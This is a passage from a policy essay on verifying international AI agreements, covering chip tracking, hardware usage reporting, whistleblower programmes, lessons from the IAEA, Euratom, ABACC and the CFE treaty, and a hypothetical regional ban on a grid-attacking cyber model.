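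The inspector could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the installed software on the next visit. But the unit could reinstall the approved version the night before. A tamper-resistant chip that blocked unapproved software would prevent this, but an army at war is unlikely to let foreigners decide which updates its drones can install, since it may need a new version every few weeks to cope with jamming.

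Inspectors would also need to know what they were testing for. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says arms control is helped by clear lines between what is allowed and what is banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites an earlier proposal that states agree on levels of functional autonomy, which would help inspectors know what to test for. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an American policy that an autonomous weapon must pass a legal review and rigorous software testing before the armed forces field it. But the government reviews its own weapons, so other states have to trust the results it reports.

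The remaining evidence becomes available only after an attack. Investigators can recover a drone's computer from the wreckage, or show that the drone selected a new target after jamming had cut the link to its pilot. But they can infer little from one drone about how an army has configured thousands of others.

### Counting chips

Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with chips, because they are physical objects made in very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

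In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to admit the inspectors.

Chips could also report where they are. A server with a known location sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of it. A slower answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. If someone extracts the secret key, another device in Frankfurt can answer for a chip that has been moved elsewhere.

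Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared. Companies had acquired about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. They had located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, several times as many as a training run on the scale of Grok 4's would need. They think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out a hidden one.

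Smuggling adds to the gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

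Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could also train one large model across several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would force inspectors to monitor fairly small sites. Their best remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else, which could carry text answers to customers but not the constant updates that training requires. This would hinder a secret training run, but it would not stop those 128 chips from running a banned model.

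### Hardware that reports its use

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to do this. Security features in the chips could record their activity, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing between them, or sensors could measure electricity use for inspectors to compare with what the owner has declared.

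Inspectors can use the sensors to check an owner's account of how its chips were used. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which can supply 1.8 million chip-days in 90 days. The owner declares 1.2 million for serving customers and 550,000 for training an approved model, and attributes the other 50,000 to repairs and idle time. Inspectors compare these totals with the power readings, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a small cluster that both sides trust. If everything matches, only the 50,000 chip-days remain in doubt. That is enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so the owner cannot have hidden a training run of 10^25.

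The same 50,000 chip-days would let the owner run more than a dozen copies of Kimi K3 continuously for the whole period. One copy needs about 32 H100s, which have less memory than AMD's newer chips. Baker and colleagues accept a limit of this kind and restrict their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. They also say that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology, and that until they do, cheats could probably get around the technical methods.

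One party may suspect that chips made by the other party's companies contain hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the processors inside. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers, which would require other methods.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is being used for, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This rule is technically sound, and a government might accept it for a commercial data centre if it feared superintelligence enough, but it would be reluctant to accept it for the computers that run its cyber defences.

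### Witnesses

People can reveal projects too small for satellites or power meters to detect. Baker and colleagues' other three methods are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and placing permanent auditors inside the leading companies, as the United States has done with resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

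These methods are cheap and available now, but they work less well when fewer people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64% with 50 people and under 10% with five. A frontier training project needs hundreds of specialists, but a military team running a downloaded model might need only five people, all vetted for keeping secrets.

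### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several public figures, including Secretary-General Guterres, suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023 without saying much about how it would work. Belfield worked out the idea in more detail, as one of four institutions that could support each other. The table's last column applies the limits described above to his proposals.

| Institution | Main task | How compliance would be checked | What it would miss |
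|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Assess large training runs beforehand and test models before release | Usage reports and audits of data centres | Secret projects of the government itself |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards, monitor them and share AI's benefits | Remote checks first, inspections of the largest clusters later | Undeclared sites and copies on a few chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to states that fail the agency's checks | A registry of numbered chips, with random audits | Smuggled chips and those sold before the registry began |
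| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models in one secure joint project | Partners would take part in the project | Projects outside the partnership |

The scheme depends on controlling access to chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes nuclear exports to most countries conditional on IAEA inspections, and Belfield would treat advanced chips the same way. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production, so this small group could enforce standards well beyond its own borders. A registry could start with reports from only six companies. States without chip industries might resent the arrangement as another division between haves and have-nots, as many resent the NPT.

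Critics of the analogy with uranium say that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training is a very physical process, even if the result is a file. He is right, so an agency of this kind could monitor training. But the file itself is intangible, as the critics say, and a military or criminal user needs only the file and a few chips.

The IAEA's history suggests other limits. The agency began work in 1957, but its members did not agree on the model for full inspections until the early 1970s. Iraq then ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted wider inspections, including of places they have not declared. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection. An AI agency with the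 same exemption would inspect companies and smaller states but not the American and Chinese armed forces.

Belfield expects an agency would probably begin without China, because of Washington's rivalry with Beijing and fears of espionage. It could then reassure allies about each other but would do little about their relations with China, which worry them most. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was more hopeful about verification between rivals. He thought governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed if they developed inspection methods that protect secrets and started early with a partial system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. His conclusion applies mainly to development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

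### Euratom

Regional bodies can do some of the inspecting. Six western European states founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, the same year the IAEA was founded, and gave it its own inspectors. Companies must report their stocks and transfers of nuclear material to the European Commission, whose inspectors may enter plants, examine records and question staff. The Commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months for breaking the rules.

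The members accepted this partly because they wanted American fuel and reactors, and the United States wanted assurance that nobody would divert them to weapons. France and the smaller members also wanted to know what West German industry was doing, while West Germany preferred a common system to one imposed on it alone. But the treaty exempts material meant for defence, so the inspectors never supervised France's bomb programme.

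When the NPT required inspections by the IAEA, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not want to give up Euratom's own inspections. Other governments, including the Soviet Union's, objected that a group of allies would be inspecting itself. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and inspects the plants, and the IAEA checks its findings and takes measurements of its own. The two duplicated a good deal of work until 1992, when they agreed to share equipment and divide routine tasks. The IAEA still draws its own conclusions, which makes the results credible outside Europe.

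### The Brazilian-Argentine agency

Argentina and Brazil, the two rivals that had stayed outside the Tlatelolco zone, had also rejected the NPT as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987. In 1991 the two governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

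ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors are specialists in the technology, and they have good reason to look carefully because their own country would be the first threatened by a neighbour's bomb. Neither government had to accept inspections that the other escaped. New civilian leaders could also use the arrangement to control their own armed forces, and both countries hoped it would make foreign technology easier to buy.

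Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991, which took effect in 1994. ABACC and the IAEA co-ordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion. ABACC gives Argentina and Brazil confidence in each other. Other countries also have a reason to believe that the two have not made a private deal, because the IAEA checks independently.

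The agencies also found a way to inspect a plant without exposing its secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, which it said contained valuable technology. The inspectors eventually accepted screens around the machines and concentrated on the uranium going in and coming out. Monitoring a computer cluster at its outside link follows similar logic, but data is harder to check than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a cluster can encrypt what it sends or save its results for later.

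A regional AI inspectorate could adopt ABACC's exchange of inspectors and its partnership with a global body. But both nuclear systems depend on material that is hard to make and easy to measure, in plants inside the region. Large chip clusters fit this description reasonably well, but copies of a model do not.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

An agreement can also fail even when its inspections work well. In 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks. States exchanged detailed lists of their equipment every year and had to admit inspectors to declared sites at short notice. They could refuse a visit to an undeclared site but had to give other assurances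 instead. Members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons and carried out thousands of inspections.

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The treaty allowed this, and Western governments knew about it, but the weapons still existed outside the region the treaty covered.

The arrangement ended for political reasons. Its members agreed on a revised treaty in 1999, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and NATO had begun to expand. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting CFE inspections. It withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day.

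Russia announced that it had stopped complying with the CFE treaty, so detecting this did not require better satellites or more thorough inspections. Verification gave the other members early warning but no way to change Russia's decision. Euratom and ABACC lasted because their members still wanted the benefits, including nuclear trade and good relations with their neighbours. The CFE's members, by contrast, no longer agreed on where Russian and NATO forces should be stationed.

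### A banned cyber model in one region

A hypothetical case shows what a regional inspectorate could and could not do. Ten neighbouring states agree that their armed forces will not run a certain open-weight model, or any version adapted from it, because it is unusually good at attacking power grids. Inspectors from each state may enter the others' declared military data centres, read purchasing records and interview staff. They may also visit any other military site at 36 hours' notice.

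In a hypothetical case, an army declares a domestic data centre with 2,000 H100s. Inspectors count the chips, install power meters and ask to check the stored models. A sealed computer could compare the stored files with the banned one and report only whether any match, keeping the army's other models private. It would look for similar files rather than an exact fingerprint, because even slight retraining changes the fingerprint but leaves most of the model's numbers close to the original's. This would catch a careless violation, but if the army keeps the file elsewhere and loads it only when needed, the inspectors must rely on their accounts of the chips' work. A 2% error in the power readings could hide the work of 40 chips, enough to run a copy of a model as large as Kimi K3.

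**Rented computers abroad.** Suppose a second army has a contractor rent one eight-chip machine in a country outside the region. The inspectors have no right to enter that data centre, and the American rule on remote computing does not cover rentals this small. The inspectors could find the contract in the defence ministry's records, unless the contractor paid through another company. The members could require their armed forces to declare all foreign computing and authorise the providers to confirm it. To investigate an undeclared rental, the members would need help from the country where the computers are. A global agreement, or a separate one with the few countries that host most large data centres, would help more than further powers within the region.

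**A copied model on a few servers.** A third army downloads the model onto a portable disk and runs it on one machine in a barracks. The machine uses about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens and fits in an ordinary building. Inspectors who suspect the site can demand a visit, but 36 hours is ample time to wipe the machine and remove the disk. A surprise visit might work if an informant told them exactly where to go, but governments are reluctant to try. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed short-notice inspections of any site since 1997, and members cannot refuse them, yet Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

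The inspectorate could therefore give the ten governments good assurance that none of them was training a frontier model at home, and some assurance about their large military data centres. It could not honestly certify that no army was running the banned model. If a government believed such a certificate and put off repairing its power grid as a result, it might be worse off than a government with no certificate. A ban on attacking each other's grids by any means would give the inspectors more evidence to examine, because an attack leaves behind damaged equipment and network records.
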